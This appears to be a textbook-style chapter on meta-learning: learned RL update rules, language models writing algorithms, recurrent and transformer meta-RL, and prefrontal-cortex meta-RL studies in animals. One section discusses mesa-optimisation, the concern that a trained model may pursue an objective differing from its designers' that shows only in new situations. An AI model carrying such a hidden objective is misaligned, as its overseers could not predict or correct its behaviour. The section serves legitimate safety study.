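Most papers compare a new learned rule with hand-designed ones, so they can't show which way of searching for rules is best. In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared several search methods by applying them to LPG, the learned penalty of Lu and colleagues, and two learned optimisers for reinforcement learning: OPEN, which has many inputs, and a simpler one that uses little beyond gradients and their running averages.

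The team's basic method was to train a neural network as the update rule, using meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the others. They then tried distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on artificial inputs and needs no further experience in the environment. The second network was the same size or had layers half as wide. They also tried to distil some of the networks into formulas. Finally, they gave the language model o3-mini a hand-designed algorithm and asked it to propose better ones, reporting the results to it after each attempt.

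The best method depended on the rule:

- For the learned penalty, the language model's proposals did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO.
- For the simple optimiser, the language model did best on both training tasks and new ones.
- For a version of OPEN without memory, the language model failed. It could not make good use of the additional inputs, such as a measure of how inactive the unit that a parameter feeds into is, and many of its programs produced errors.
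- For OPEN with memory, the language model's best proposal was almost identical to Adam, but it transferred better than the trained network.
- For LPG, there was no known algorithm from which the language model could start. Distillation improved average performance on new games, though the results varied widely.

Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model to propose the rule when it has few, easily understood inputs, a good starting algorithm exists and the user can tune the result on the new task. For rules with many inputs, they recommend training a network. Distilling a network into another of the same size is usually worth trying because it takes little compute and sometimes improves generalisation. Distilling a network into formulas rarely helped, and it failed when there were many inputs.

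Language models are attractive partly because they need few attempts, typically tens of candidates, whereas the evolutionary search that found the optimiser Lion evaluated 30,000 in a single run. However, the language model's optimisers had a learning rate tuned for each environment, which gave them an advantage on new tasks. Goldie and colleagues also meta-trained each rule only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

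### Rules written by language models

Stronger language models can write whole training procedures. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrite and combine programs over ten generations. Each program trained agents on five tasks, and the best survived. To encourage unusual ideas, the researchers banned actor-critic methods, temporal differences and bootstrapped values.

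The two best programs, both from GPT-5.2, learn a model of the environment and use it to predict a few steps ahead. One trains the policy to imitate the resulting plans, and the other adjusts the policy by differentiating through the predicted steps. The researchers tuned both programs and compared them with four hand-designed methods on ten tasks. The better of the two beat every hand-designed method on three tasks, tied for first on two and lost to at least one on five. It scored 248 on a swimming task where PPO scored 95, but 1,604 on a walking task where PPO scored 3,163. These are the best scores at any point in training, and the agents often got worse afterwards.

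When Sygkounas and colleagues added a bootstrapped value estimate to one of the programs, its best scores fell on all three tasks they reported, but its results varied less between runs. Value functions are therefore not essential for learning these tasks, though they may make learning more reliable. The researchers describe both programs as new combinations of known ideas.

Weaker models struggle to match standard methods. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write parts of training programs for a range of problems, including reinforcement learning, and scored them on datasets they had not seen. The models produced working code in 52% to 66% of attempts, and none beat the standard algorithms overall. In reinforcement learning, they succeeded less often when they had to write more parts.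 The best models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger, so these results probably underestimate what language models can now do.

A search over programs can also overfit. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to improve an algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithm updates a table of regrets rather than the weights of a network. Each regret records how much better an alternative action would have done. The evolved version came closer to unbeatable play than seven hand-designed ones on 15 of 18 games.

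The researchers then reduced the evolved algorithm to its three most important features. On the four games used in the search, the simplified version was typically about six times as exploitable as the evolved one, but on the other games it was about 24% less exploitable. One feature it kept was ignoring the first 500 rounds when averaging its strategy. Every run in the search and the tests lasted 1,000 rounds, so the best delay could well be different for longer or shorter runs.

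## How can a network learn a new task while its weights stay fixed?

The rules in the last section, from LPG to DiscoRL, all change an agent's weights. A recurrent network can also learn with its weights frozen, by storing information about the task in its activity. Younger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with networks that received the right answer after every question. In 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), published within weeks of each other, extended the method to tasks where the only feedback is reward.

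### How the training works

At every step, the RL² network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended. It outputs a probability for each possible action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution and reset the network's state.
2. Let the agent act in the task for a set number of episodes. The state carries over from one episode to the next, so the agent can use in the second what it found out in the first.
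3. Change the weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so as to raise the total reward over all these episodes.
4. Return to step 1 with a new task.

Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, for the outer loop, while Wang and colleagues used A2C. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights and give the network new tasks. The inner loop is then whatever computation the network performs on its record of actions and rewards. The network receives no label identifying the task, and the best actions differ between tasks, so it can do well only by inferring the task from experience.

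### A bandit, pull by pull

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm gives a reward with its own unknown probability, and the agent has a limited number of pulls. It has to explore the arms to find a good one, but every pull of a bad arm is a pull it could have used to exploit a better one.

Suppose each task has two arms and ten pulls. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in every task. Arm B's probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each task. The weights can store A's probability, which never changes, but the network has to keep track of B's in its activity.

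On average, B pays half the time, so an agent with a single pull should choose A. Over ten pulls, always choosing A brings 6 on average. Another policy is to pull B once, stay with it if it pays and otherwise switch to A. The first pull brings 0.5 on average. If B pays on that pull, it will pay on two thirds of later pulls, on average. Each of the other nine pulls therefore brings an average of 0.67 if the agent stays with B and 0.6 if it switches to A. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 6.2.

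After n pulls of B with s payouts, the best estimate of its probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One task might go like this:

| Pull | Arm | Reward | Estimate for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.67 |

After the third pull, the two arms look equally good, but B is still the better choice because it may pay much more than 0.6, and if it pays less, the agent can go back to A. If B had paid nothing on the first pull, the estimate would have dropped to 0.33, and the agent should have switched to A permanently.

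The outer loop makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to more reward over the network's whole time on a task, without calculating any of this. Starting with B lowers the immediate reward by 0.1 but raises the average total by at least 0.2, so training reinforces it. If only the next reward counted, training would eliminate exploration.

### Results against hand-designed strategies

Researchers often measure performance on bandits by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. If arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B gives the same reward with probability 0.9, each pull of A adds 0.3 to the regret. Maximising the average total reward is the same as minimising the average regret.

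Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several hand-designed strategies. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest sum of estimated payout and a bonus, which is larger for arms with few pulls so far. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout probability for each arm, based on the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be as attractive as playing the arm with the freedom to stop at any time. An untested arm has an index above its expected payout because it might turn out to be very good. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less.

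These are the average total rewards when each arm's probability can be anything from 0 to 1:

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

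With 50 arms and ten pulls, RL² scored 6.8 and the Gittins index 6.5. Duan and colleagues had trained the network for exactly this situation, while the Gittins index, which they had to approximate, has no optimality guarantee for a fixed number of pulls. Over 500 pulls, RL² scored 438.9, well below the Gittins index at 463.7.

To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy. It then performed as well as that strategy. The network was therefore capable of a better strategy, but the outer reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find it. Outer-loop algorithms have improved since these results from 2016.

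RL² showed the same pattern on random problems with ten states and five actions. It beat every hand-designed method when it had 10 episodes per task, but not when it had 100. In small mazes viewed through a simulated camera, its best run took an average of 52 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. Sometimes it failed to retain the target's location and searched again.

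### Strategies that fit the training tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 LSTM units on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls each. It had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, though not as low as the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance. The outer loop still used the reward to adjust the weights, but the network could no longer tell which arm had given a reward.

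They also trained networks on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so that every pull gave information about both arms. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent, because their learned strategy relied on one arm's probability being high when the other's was low.

Another experiment tested whether the network would give up immediate reward to gain information. One of ten ordinary arms gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm gave 5. With five pulls per task, testing the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the best arm once it is found earns an average total of 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, which earns an average of 20.55.

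The payout probabilities changed quickly in some tasks and slowly in others. The researchers fitted the simple value update ηδ to the network's choices, as a neuroscientist might do with a rat's. The estimated learning rate η was higher when the probabilities changed quickly, although the weights were frozen throughout. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for random lapses, which suggests that the network was not following exactly this rule, and that a formula can describe a learner's choices quite well without being the rule that produced them.

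Wang and colleagues also adapted Harlow's monkey experiment for a network, using pairs of unfamiliar photographs. With the best settings, 43% of training runs produced a network that chose the rewarded picture from the second trial onwards, whatever it had chosen on the first. Members of the group later based a theory of the prefrontal cortex on such networks.

### Why the ideal solution is Bayes-optimal

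A Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected reward possible given the task distribution and everything the agent has seen so far. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why meta-training should lead to such a policy even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network.

Suppose each task is a coin with its own bias, all biases are equally likely, and the network has to predict the next toss. Coins that favour heads produce more of the training sequences that begin with two heads and one tail than coins that favour tails do, so in a large sample about 60% of these sequences continue with heads. The network's loss is lowest if it predicts heads with probability 0.6, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule, (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). The network never has to calculate how likely each bias is, because the sequences that begin this way already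 contain the right mixture of coins.

The same reasoning applies to actions. The outer loop maximises average reward over the task distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy by definition has the highest average, so it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. To follow this policy, the network's state must hold a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant in the history. For repeated flips of a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, since their order doesn't matter.

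The argument assumes that the network has enough memory, that training finds the best solution, and that new tasks come from the same distribution. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption about training very strong. Training did not find the best solution when RL² was applied to a bandit problem with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

On small problems, training can bring a network very close to the best possible behaviour. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

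They then compared what the two kinds of agent stored. They trained a second network to translate the first network's state into the Bayes-optimal agent's state, and the translated state led to the right output. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the first network kept unnecessary details. For example, it might have different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the Bayes-optimal agent has one state for both.

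A close match between states is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that could be translated well, because a large random network tends to respond differently to every history. The translated states of trained networks also produced the right outputs, which is stronger evidence.

### When the best solution is not to learn

In the example with arms A and B, exploration increases the expected total reward only if the agent has at least four pulls. With three or fewer, the best policy is to choose A every time, even though B is better in 40% of tasks. Meta-training would then produce a network that ignores its rewards.

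Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this happens in a similar bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other's average payout varies between tasks around a mean of −1, and each single payout is noisy. If the agent explores the risky arm for n of its T pulls, its expected total is

−n + (T − n) × G(n)

where G(n) is the average gain per remaining pull from knowing what n pulls have revealed. The best n can be zero for two reasons. If tasks vary little, the risky arm is almost never better. If the payouts are very noisy, the agent can't find out which arm is better soon enough to benefit, even when knowing it would be valuable. Longer lives make learning worthwhile in more cases.

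Networks trained by recurrent meta-reinforcement learning followed this theory closely. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights on a task where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some never tried the risky arm, while others explored it and learned. The average behaviour of such a group could therefore reflect a strategy that none of the networks uses.

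How long agents lived in training also affected the results in a grid world with three rewards. Agents with short lives always walked to a small reward in a fixed place, while agents with longer lives searched for larger rewards whose positions varied. Agents did worse when their lives were much shorter or longer in testing than in training. Learned optimisers trained on short unrolls have a similar problem. Lange and Sprekeler warn that training a robot to adapt very quickly could make it explore too little.

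### Transformers and the Adaptive Agent

A recurrent network compresses its whole history into a state of fixed size. A transformer instead keeps a record of many past steps and uses a mechanism called attention to look up the relevant ones. Its weights can stay fixed while this record grows, so the same training method works.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied this approach on a much larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks have hidden rules that the agent has to discover by experiment, for example that two objects turn into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task, and its memory carries over from one attempt to the next.

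AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six attempts at each. On more than 80% of 1,000 new test tasks, its score on the last attempt rose with the number of attempts. It kept improving with up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as in training. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only for single attempts.

On 30 tasks designed by people, AdA improved about as fast as human players, at least over the first few attempts. It also scored higher, but the players reported delays in the game that may have held them back. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, it had to use one object to move another, which is very rare in its training world.

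Three choices contributed to the result:

- An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks. Adding attention to it recovered most of the transformer's performance.
- Choosing training tasks of suitable difficulty worked much better than choosing them at random, since most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from.
- A larger pool of training tasks gave better results, especially with a larger network.

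The basic method is still in use. *METTA* (2026), for example, gives an agent one memory for events within an episode and another for what it learns across episodes, and trains the whole system with PPO.

### Language-model agents

A language model can also learn a new task from the text in its context, with its weights fixed. It is hard to say whether this counts as meta-learning. Hoppmann and Scholz argue that answering this requires more precise definitions and measures than researchers have generally used.

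The connection is clearer when researchers explicitly train a language model to learn over several attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with LaMer in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, using a small 4-billion-parameter model. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong and what to do next. It then retries the task with its notes and a record of earlier attempts in its context.

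For actions in the first attempt, the return that training maximises is

g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

where each g is the reward in one attempt. A success on the second attempt therefore counts for 60% as much as one on the first. This makes early exploration worthwhile if it greatly improves later attempts, but still gives the agent a reason to succeed quickly. The table compares LaMer with the best standard reinforcement learning method in the study. It shows success rates on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site:

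| Task | Standard method, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Standard method, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Two more attempts helped the standard agent very little, because it tended to repeat itself. LaMer did worse on the first attempt at two of the tasks but gained much more from the two later attempts. A user who gives an agent only one chance might therefore prefer the standard method. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it has to make its attempts one after another.

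LaMer also did better on two kinds of household task absent from its training, with success rates of 81% against 58% on one and 50% against 36% on the other. In a separate test on the three original tasks, keeping only the notes in the context worked better than keeping both the notes and the full record, raising success in Minesweeper from 74.4% to 80.5%.

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count only the reward from the last attempt, so early failures are not penalised. They apply this to games against other agents, where the aim is to find an opponent's weaknesses and then exploit them. Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly had to choose whether to score an optimiser on its final loss or on the loss at every step.

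### Are these networks evidence of mesa-optimisation?

Mesa-optimisation means that a trained model itself searches for ways to meet an objective. It concerns AI safety researchers because the model's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on, and the difference might show only in new situations.

Some researchers saw the results of recurrent meta-reinforcement learning as a warning that larger networks, like the small ones studied, might develop learning algorithms that nobody had designed. Wang and colleagues described the trained network as implementing a learning algorithm entirely separate from the one that had trained it, with its own learning rate and its own way of exploring. This second algorithm seemed to require only a network with memory, training by reinforcement learning and a series of related tasks, all of which are common.

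Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise even from a single continuous stream of data. A network with a limited number of states must return to some of them repeatedly, and the stretch of data after each return acts like a new task. The designers then have little control over what the network meta-learns, which Ortega and colleagues regard as an open problem for AI safety.

Critics replied that the results follow from elementary reinforcement learning theory. When an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy has to depend on what it has seen before, which in a bandit task includes past rewards. People call the resulting behaviour a learning algorithm because researchers have traditionally studied bandits as learning problems. The critics also pointed out that one can infer little about what happens inside a network from its behaviour. A fixed habit of staying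 with an arm that has just given a reward looks like learning, but involves no search. On this view, the results should not make anyone think mesa-optimisation more likely.

Such a simple habit can't explain all the results. It would not lead a network to pull a poor arm to gain information, and the networks of Mikulik and colleagues clearly kept track of the relevant statistics. But a network can track statistics without searching, that is, without comparing possible actions against an objective. It can go directly from the numbers of wins and losses to an action, much like looking up an answer in a table. The account by Ortega and colleagues, in which most of the calculation takes place during training, suggests something like this. The bandit experiments therefore show that networks can learn how to learn, but not that they contain mesa-optimisers.

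Some of the safety concern remains even if the networks don't search. The networks trained on linked arms still treated the arms as linked when they were independent, and a more capable learner could make a similar mistake with worse consequences. It is harder to tell whether larger agents search. AdA's systematic testing of object combinations could come from an internal search or from exploration habits that worked well in billions of training tasks, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

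## Does the prefrontal cortex learn in this way?

The recurrent networks of the last section learn on two timescales. Training slowly sets their weights, and their activity then adapts to each new task within a few trials. Brains also have connections that change slowly and activity that changes from moment to moment. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) proposes that the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way. This region at the front of the brain is important for planning and for adjusting behaviour when circumstances change. In this theory, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly tunes the prefrontal network's connections until the network can learn new tasks through its activity alone.

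The theory combines three claims: animals learn to learn, prefrontal activity carries their fast learning, and reinforcement learning driven by dopamine trained the network that learns fast. Many experiments support the first claim. The evidence for the second is good but incomplete, and there is little direct evidence that dopamine-driven learning trained the network.

### The theory and the findings behind it

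Dopamine neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like the prediction error δ. In the standard account, this signal changes the strength of synapses in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Actions that lead to unexpected rewards then become more likely. Wang and colleagues pointed to two sets of findings that this account does not easily explain:

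- Prefrontal neurons keep track of recent choices and rewards and convert them into values that guide the next choice. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to run a reinforcement learning algorithm in its activity, while dopamine runs another through synapses.
- Dopamine signals reflect knowledge of how a task works. Some theorists had assigned model-based learning, which uses such knowledge, to the prefrontal cortex, and model-free learning, which only links actions to the rewards that follow them, to dopamine. On that view, dopamine signals should not depend on the task's structure.

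The new theory has three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it. The network receives information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
2. Dopamine carries a prediction error that adjusts the network's synapses by model-free reinforcement learning.
3. The animal faces a series of related tasks instead of a single one.

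All three came from earlier research. Wang and colleagues added that a network meeting all three can develop a second learning algorithm in its activity, as their artificial agents had in 2016.

### Six simulations

To test the idea, the team modelled the whole prefrontal network as a single LSTM. They trained it by reinforcement learning on versions of tasks from published experiments, then froze its weights before testing it. They looked for qualitative matches with the published results and did not fit the model's parameters to the data.

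One simulation was based on an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of giving juice changed from time to time. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each target, and their prefrontal neurons encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current values. The network chose in much the same way, and its units encoded the same quantities.

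Another simulation concerned the learning rate. In the original experiment, people chose between two options whose chances of reward were steady in some periods and volatile in others, and they learned faster in the volatile periods. The network also learned faster in those periods, like the agents of 2016, and about 37% of its units tracked how volatile the task was. The outer loop had adjusted the weights with a learning rate of 0.00005, whereas the learning rates that described the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger. The two are not strictly comparable, because the outer rate applies to weights and the inner one to values. But a simple value estimate with a learning rate of 0.00005 would need almost 14,000 outcomes to move halfway to a new level, while one with a rate of 0.2 would need about three.

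The network also reproduced a dopamine response to values that monkeys had only inferred. In this task, either the left or the right target gave juice, and the two swapped roles from time to time. Suppose the left target has been giving juice and then gives none. A simple value update lowers the value of the left target but leaves the right one unchanged until the monkey tries it. But in the experiment, the dopamine response to the other target changed as soon as that target next appeared. In the model, the value estimate in the prediction error comes from the recurrent network, which has learned that one target starts giving juice when the other stops. The match was imperfect, because the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded less to inferred changes than to experienced ones.

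The two-step task tests for model-based learning more directly. An animal chooses between two actions, A and B. A leads to state 1 in 80% of trials and to state 2 in the rest, while B does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. Suppose the animal chooses A, arrives in state 2 by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A because a reward followed it, whereas a model-based learner switches to B because B usually leads to state 2.

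Rats and people typically show the model-based pattern, and so did the network, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. In the network that the team analysed in detail, the prediction errors closely followed those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. However, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) point out in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* that an agent would produce the model-based pattern without planning if it inferred which state was currently more likely to give reward and had a fixed habit for each case.

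Wang and colleagues also returned to their version of Harlow's experiment and compared the networks' learning curves with those of his monkeys. The curves looked alike, but the networks' curves were averaged over only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest level of performance. As in 2016, training did not reliably produce the ability.

The last simulation modelled an experiment in which researchers changed dopamine activity directly. Animals chose a lever less often after researchers blocked dopamine when the lever delivered food, and more often after they triggered dopamine when the lever delivered no food. In the standard account, dopamine changed the animals' choices by changing synapses. Wang and colleagues replaced their network's reward input with the prediction error, then altered that input. The network's choices shifted in the same way even though its weights were fixed.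 Dopamine could therefore inform the prefrontal cortex about rewards as well as train it, but the result does not favour either account because both explain it.

Qualitative matches like these are fairly weak evidence that the brain works like the network. Training pushes a network towards a strategy that earns plenty of reward, and animals that practise a task also tend to find a good strategy. The two could therefore behave alike, and even track the same quantities, while working quite differently.

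The model also treats several brain regions as one uniform network, a simplification the team acknowledged. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded 661 neurons in four regions while two monkeys performed a two-step task. The anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal region, most clearly encoded the combination of reward, transition and choice that a model-based strategy needs. In both parts of the striatum they studied, neurons responded positively to the current reward and negatively to the previous one, as a prediction error would. A fuller version of the theory would have to explain these regional differences.

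### Do animals learn to learn?

Experiments since Harlow's work with monkeys have found rapid learning in other species. In Levi, Aviv and Stark's *Learning to learn* (2024), experienced mice learned a new rule for telling visual stimuli apart after five training trials and three test trials. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* reports that rats and people find a rule by testing one hypothesis after another, and that earlier experience speeds this up.

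It is harder to show that practice has changed a particular part of the learning process. An apparent change in someone's learning rate could be a temporary reaction to recent surprises. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) designed a computer game to separate such reactions from learning rates that people had acquired over many visits to the same place.

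Players took a boat to one of six locations around an island and dropped a cage to catch crabs. On each visit, the crabs gathered around a new average position, and their actual position varied from trial to trial. If P is the variance of the average position between visits and S is the variance around it within a visit, the best learning rate after the first observation is

P / (P + S)

For example, a player should move the cage 90% of the way to where the crabs appeared if P is 9 and S is 1, but only 10% of the way if P is 1 and S is 9, because the crabs' position is then mostly chance. The sum P + S was the same at every location, and the first cage always dropped in the centre, so the first error of a visit did not reveal the right learning rate. Players could know it only from earlier visits.

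In the first experiment, 50 people made 60 visits of ten trials each. After the first error, they moved the cage further at locations with little noise than at locations with a lot. A second experiment with 53 people confirmed this, and the differences between locations also grew significantly over the session, which was not clear in the first experiment.

People also lowered their learning rates within each visit as they gained experience. The rates levelled off at about 0.3, whereas the optimal rate would have kept falling towards zero. The best of six statistical models combined a starting rate that people had learned for each type of location with adjustments after each error.

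These results strongly support the claim that animals, including people, learn to learn, but they don't establish how. Harlow's monkeys may only have generalised their expectations of reward, as Medin thought, and the rats and people who tested hypotheses may have used a different process from the mice.

### Does prefrontal activity carry the fast learning?

The theory predicts that blocking lasting changes in prefrontal synapses should slow improvement over weeks of practice, but should not stop an expert from learning within a session. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that encodes the value of choices.

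The mice licked to the left or right for water. In a typical period, one side received a new reward with probability 0.6 per trial and the other with probability 0.1, and an uncollected reward stayed available. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. With practice, the mice relied more on recent rewards when choosing a side.

The researchers used a protein to block plasticity. Under blue light, it inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for lasting strengthening. They switched the light on for three seconds after every choice in 30 consecutive sessions. The five mice with the inhibitor performed as well as five control mice in the first five sessions, but then fell behind and relied less on past rewards. The researchers then trained five other mice to expert level before using the light in every second session. The light had no detectable effect on these mice's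 choices.

In a separate experiment, the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of six expert mice between choices on about 13% of trials. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using past rewards and relied instead on a preference for one side. Together, the experiments suggest that slow improvement depends on lasting changes to orbitofrontal synapses, while expert choices depend on orbitofrontal activity.

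The silencing also suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex does not do all the fast learning. The silencing lasted for most of the time between choices, so it should have erased any memory of recent rewards held only in that region's activity. Yet the mice largely returned to using past rewards on the following trials, so other regions probably hold that memory too.

The lack of an effect in experts is weaker evidence than the effect during training, because a test of five mice could easily miss a small change. Hattori and colleagues also note that the inhibitor does not block every form of plasticity. For example, synapses can strengthen briefly after a burst of activity, which is called facilitation. Le Moing, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Mice with impaired synaptic facilitation exhibit deficits in cognitive flexibility*, tested mice without a protein that many synapses need for facilitation.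 The mice learned fixed links between actions and rewards as well as normal mice, but did worse when the links changed. Fast learning may therefore depend partly on brief changes in synapses, although this experiment does not show which brain region was responsible.

Hattori and colleagues also trained five recurrent networks on the task. Value signals grew stronger and more stable during training in both the networks and the mice, except that one signal did not strengthen in the mice. But the researchers had allowed the networks' weights to change only between sessions, so within a session the networks could learn only through their activity. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that mice use the same mechanism. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate between sides, which is a good way to collect rewards that have built up.

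Recordings from monkeys show how prefrontal activity could store the results of several trials. In Kim, Chow and Averbeck's *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025), two monkeys chose between an option that was rewarded 70% of the time and one that was rewarded 30% of the time. These probabilities swapped once in each block of 80 trials. In each of eight sessions, the researchers analysed between 573 and 1,023 prefrontal neurons, and extracted a signal that tracked the probability that the swap had already happened.

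A missing reward usually raised this signal and a reward lowered it, so the signal worked as a running tally. It was steady at the start of each trial and changed a lot while the monkey made its choice, but its starting value still predicted its later course with an average error of 13% of the signal's size. The prefrontal cortex can apparently hold the tally while also controlling the monkey's behaviour.

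Kim and colleagues found similar signals in 40 recurrent networks. Changing the signal made the networks switch options earlier or later. The researchers did not change the signal in the monkeys, so it remains uncertain whether the monkeys' choices depended on it.

Neither study shows an animal's activity coming to follow a new update rule. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, looked for this in four rats that foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two places that could give food. After the rats had practised for one to two weeks, the researchers made the chance of food in a patch fall while a rat stayed there and recover when it went to another.

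At first, the rats tended to stay until the food ran out. Later, they often left a good patch for a brief visit to a worse one and then returned, even if the worse patch had just rewarded them. Sun and colleagues fitted the rats' choices with a learning model that included a factor for how much each visit reduced the chance of food. The factor fell from about 1 (no reduction) to near the true value of 0.8.

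The researchers also recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, and used their activity to estimate how attractive the rats found leaving the current patch. On the first day with the new rule, getting food in a new patch made leaving less attractive. By days five to seven, getting food there made leaving more attractive, because the rats had learned that the patch would soon run low. The same event now had the opposite effect, so the update rule had changed.

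In three of the four rats, the estimate also dropped more sharply in the later sessions when the rat entered a new patch, before it found out whether there was food. This suggests the rats expected the patch to have recovered. Sun and colleagues excluded a fifth rat, which had a different training history and whose choices their model fitted poorly. They did not measure synapses, so they can't say what caused the activity to change.

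Simoens and colleagues found a possible human parallel when they scanned the people in their second experiment. As players arrived at a location, before any crabs appeared, activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex were more alike for locations that needed the same learning rate, and this similarity grew from the first half of the session to the second. The region could have encoded how noisy each location was instead of the learning rate. Brain scans of this kind also can't show whether synapses or lasting activity held the information.

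There is good evidence that prefrontal activity contributes to fast learning, but not that it accounts for all of it. According to Emory News' *How mice learn to think out of the box* (2026), biologists found that the prefrontal cortex sometimes even prevents mice from adopting a better way to solve a problem.

### Did dopamine train the network?

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues examined what dopamine does in mice that already know a task well. They trained the mice for four to six weeks on a two-step task in which each choice, left or right, usually led to a particular port, upper or lower. When one port was likely to give water, the other was not. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response to reaching the lower port on the next trial was weaker. The dopamine signal therefore reflected an inference about the lower port, much as it did in the simulation of the monkeys with two targets.

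The researchers then tested whether dopamine causes such inferences. They used light to trigger dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven mice, with five others as controls. Triggering the neurons when the mice learned whether they would get water had no effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times as probable if the stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons in another seven mice also had no effect. The same mice repeated an action more often if stimulation followed it immediately, and less often if inhibition did, so the methods worked.

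Rewards can therefore change the choices of experienced mice without dopamine. This fits the idea that fast learning happens through neural activity. It also counts against the version of the theory in which dopamine itself carries reward information to the prefrontal cortex, at least in this task, though that information could still arrive through taste or sound. The earlier lever experiment does not contradict this, because the outcome there followed the choice directly, so dopamine could have strengthened the choice in the standard way.

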